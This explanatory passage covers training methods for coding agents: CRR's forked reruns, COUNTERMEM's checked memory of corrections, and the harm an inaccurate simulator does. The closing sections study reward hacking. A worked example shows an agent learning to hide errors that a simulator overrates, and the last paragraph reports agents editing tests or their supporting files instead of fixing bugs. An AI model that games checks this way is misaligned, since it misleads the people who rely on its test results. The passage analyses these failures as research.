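Forks took 133 of CRR's 321 hours. To check whether the extra computing explained the gain, Li and colleagues kept training GRPO until it had used as much time as CRR, but it reached only 36.7%. CRR also beat the shorter GRPO training by 4.8 and 4.7 points on two other sets of software tasks, so faults in SWE-bench Verified are less likely to explain the result.

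The forks helped partly by finding more successful runs to learn from, but using them to assign credit helped more. Li and colleagues tested this by training another agent with the same kind of forks, but replacing the original run with a fork whenever the fork did better. With 48 H100-hours per agent, this one solved 34.4% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for CRR and 33.3% for GRPO.

The comparison was also easy in 12% of the forks that Li and colleagues examined, because the alternative action was invalid. When they filtered out alternatives that failed a syntax and format check, the score was 36.4% instead of 36.2%, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on such forks.

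CRR needs an environment that it can restore exactly and with little overhead. When Li and colleagues doubled the overhead of restoring and replaying, CRR's lead over GRPO in the 48-hour test fell from 2.8 points to 1.4, and when they quadrupled it, the lead disappeared. They also used only tasks whose tests gave the same results in three runs of the correct solution. This makes the tests repeatable, but the agent still acts at random, so even a fork that changes nothing can continue differently from the original run.

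### Storing corrections that passed a check

Retraining is slow, and many users of a model can't change its weights. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) instead stores the results of forks as advice. When an action fails, the model proposes up to four small edits to it. A test suite, proof checker or similar program tries each edit from a copy of the same state and scores the result from 0 to 1. An edit can be stored only if it raises the score by more than 0.05.

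For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" might wrongly use `age > 18`. The system tries `age >= 18`, and the checker confirms that the result is better. The system then saves a record of both versions, their results, and the condition that the correction applies only if the request includes the boundary. On later tasks, the system finds up to three records whose conditions fit, and a small network trained by reward picks one or none. The language model reads the chosen record and may revise its draft. The store holds at most 200 records and doesn't change during the final tests.

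Pu and colleagues compared this with ReAct and Reflexion on 12 benchmarks, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. Scores rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 12.6 points. In a comparison covering mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems, they also removed the checks and the storage separately. The gains in points were:

| What the agent received | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
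| Stored suggestions that nobody had tested | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Tested alternatives for the current task, with nothing stored | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Stored corrections that had passed a test | +18.5 | +8.2 |

Comparing the first and last rows gives the most direct evidence here about who should confirm a failure, because the same model proposed the advice in both. Unchecked advice helped a little but raised the number of checks ReAct needed per solved task from 9.6 to 10.4, while checked advice lowered it to 7.0.

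The size of these gains is less certain than their direction. Without added memory, gpt-oss-120b scored 26.8 on database queries with ReAct and 54.6 with Reflexion, but on coding it did worse with Reflexion than with ReAct. Pu and colleagues don't explain these differences. One of their database configurations has only 40 test tasks, which would give a single score a standard error of about 8 points.

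Agents with checked memory used 7.7% to 42.0% fewer tokens than agents without it on the same four kinds of task, tested with two language models. These figures exclude training the network that picks the records. Four alternative memory systems and a method that generated several candidates per task scored lower on average than checked memory in every combination of model and agent. The candidate method also used 8.2 to 10.0 million tokens, compared with 2.9 to 4.8 million for checked memory.

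A correction that passes its test can still do harm elsewhere. The test shows that the correction worked in one state, and the stored condition is the model's guess about where else it will work. Pu and colleagues wrote tasks that resembled old ones but made the old correction wrong, such as a query for people "strictly above" 18. Using a record made things worse in 11.8% of cases, and in 34.2% when they removed the stored conditions.

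### Learning a simulator's mistakes

An agent that trains inside an inaccurate simulator can get worse at the real task while its simulated results improve. Training reinforces actions that earn high simulated rewards, whether the actions are good or the simulator overestimates their reward. The agent cannot distinguish these cases using the simulator alone.

Suppose a coding agent trains on a learned model that predicts test results. It has two ways to handle a crash. It can repair the cause, which passes the real tests 60% of the time, as the simulator correctly predicts. Or it can add code that hides the error. This passes the real tests only 10% of the time, but the simulator predicts 90%, because the few recorded patches of this kind happened to pass. If the agent hides errors in a share s of its runs, its success rates are

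simulated: 0.6 + 0.3s

real: 0.6 − 0.5s

At first the agent hides errors in 5% of runs. The simulator predicts 61.5% success and the real rate is 57.5%, so it would look accurate to within 4 points in a check on ordinary runs. But hiding errors more often always raises the simulated reward, so training makes the agent do it more. When the agent hides errors in 95% of runs, the simulator predicts 88.5% success and the real rate is 12.5%. The error grows because training has moved the agent towards the actions that the unchanged simulator predicts worst.

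More simulated training makes this worse, and so does averaging more simulated runs, because every run repeats the same mistake. Random errors do less damage. When Li and colleagues replaced the output of 10% of replayed steps with output from other recorded reruns, CRR's score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%, still above GRPO's 33.4%. Those errors had little consistent direction, so the agent had little to exploit during training. The world model that Liu and colleagues trained made consistent errors. On household tasks, it rated random actions almost as highly as the agent's own, so training in it would do little to discourage random actions.

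ECHO has a small version of the same problem because it keeps the shorter of two imagined plans for a goal. A plan that omits a necessary step is shorter than a correct one, so the rule can replace a working plan with a broken one. Hu and colleagues say that very short, useless plans were rare in their experience, but they suggest looking for a better rule.

The robots were protected from errors in their self-models because they soon had to walk. If a self-model overrated a gait, that gait would have failed on the first real attempt, and the robot could have corrected the model before planning further. An agent can do the same by regularly trying the actions it newly prefers in the real environment and adding the results to the simulator's training data. It can also train several simulators and run real tests where their predictions differ, as Bongard's robot did with its movements. Such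 tests only expose mistakes that the simulators don't share.

Real execution doesn't remove the problem completely, because a test suite is also an imperfect measure of whether software works. Li and colleagues found that some agents edited the tests or their supporting files instead of fixing the bug. Such patches can pass without repairing anything, so the researchers counted them as failures in their analysis. About 3.9% of all tasks ended this way after CRR, compared with 4.3% after ordinary GRPO. More precise credit can't be expected to fix this, because if a fork succeeds by weakening a test, CRR will reward that edit as precisely as it would a real repair. Restoring the original test files before scoring would remove the reward for editing them, but an agent could still learn to write patches that pass only because the tests are incomplete.
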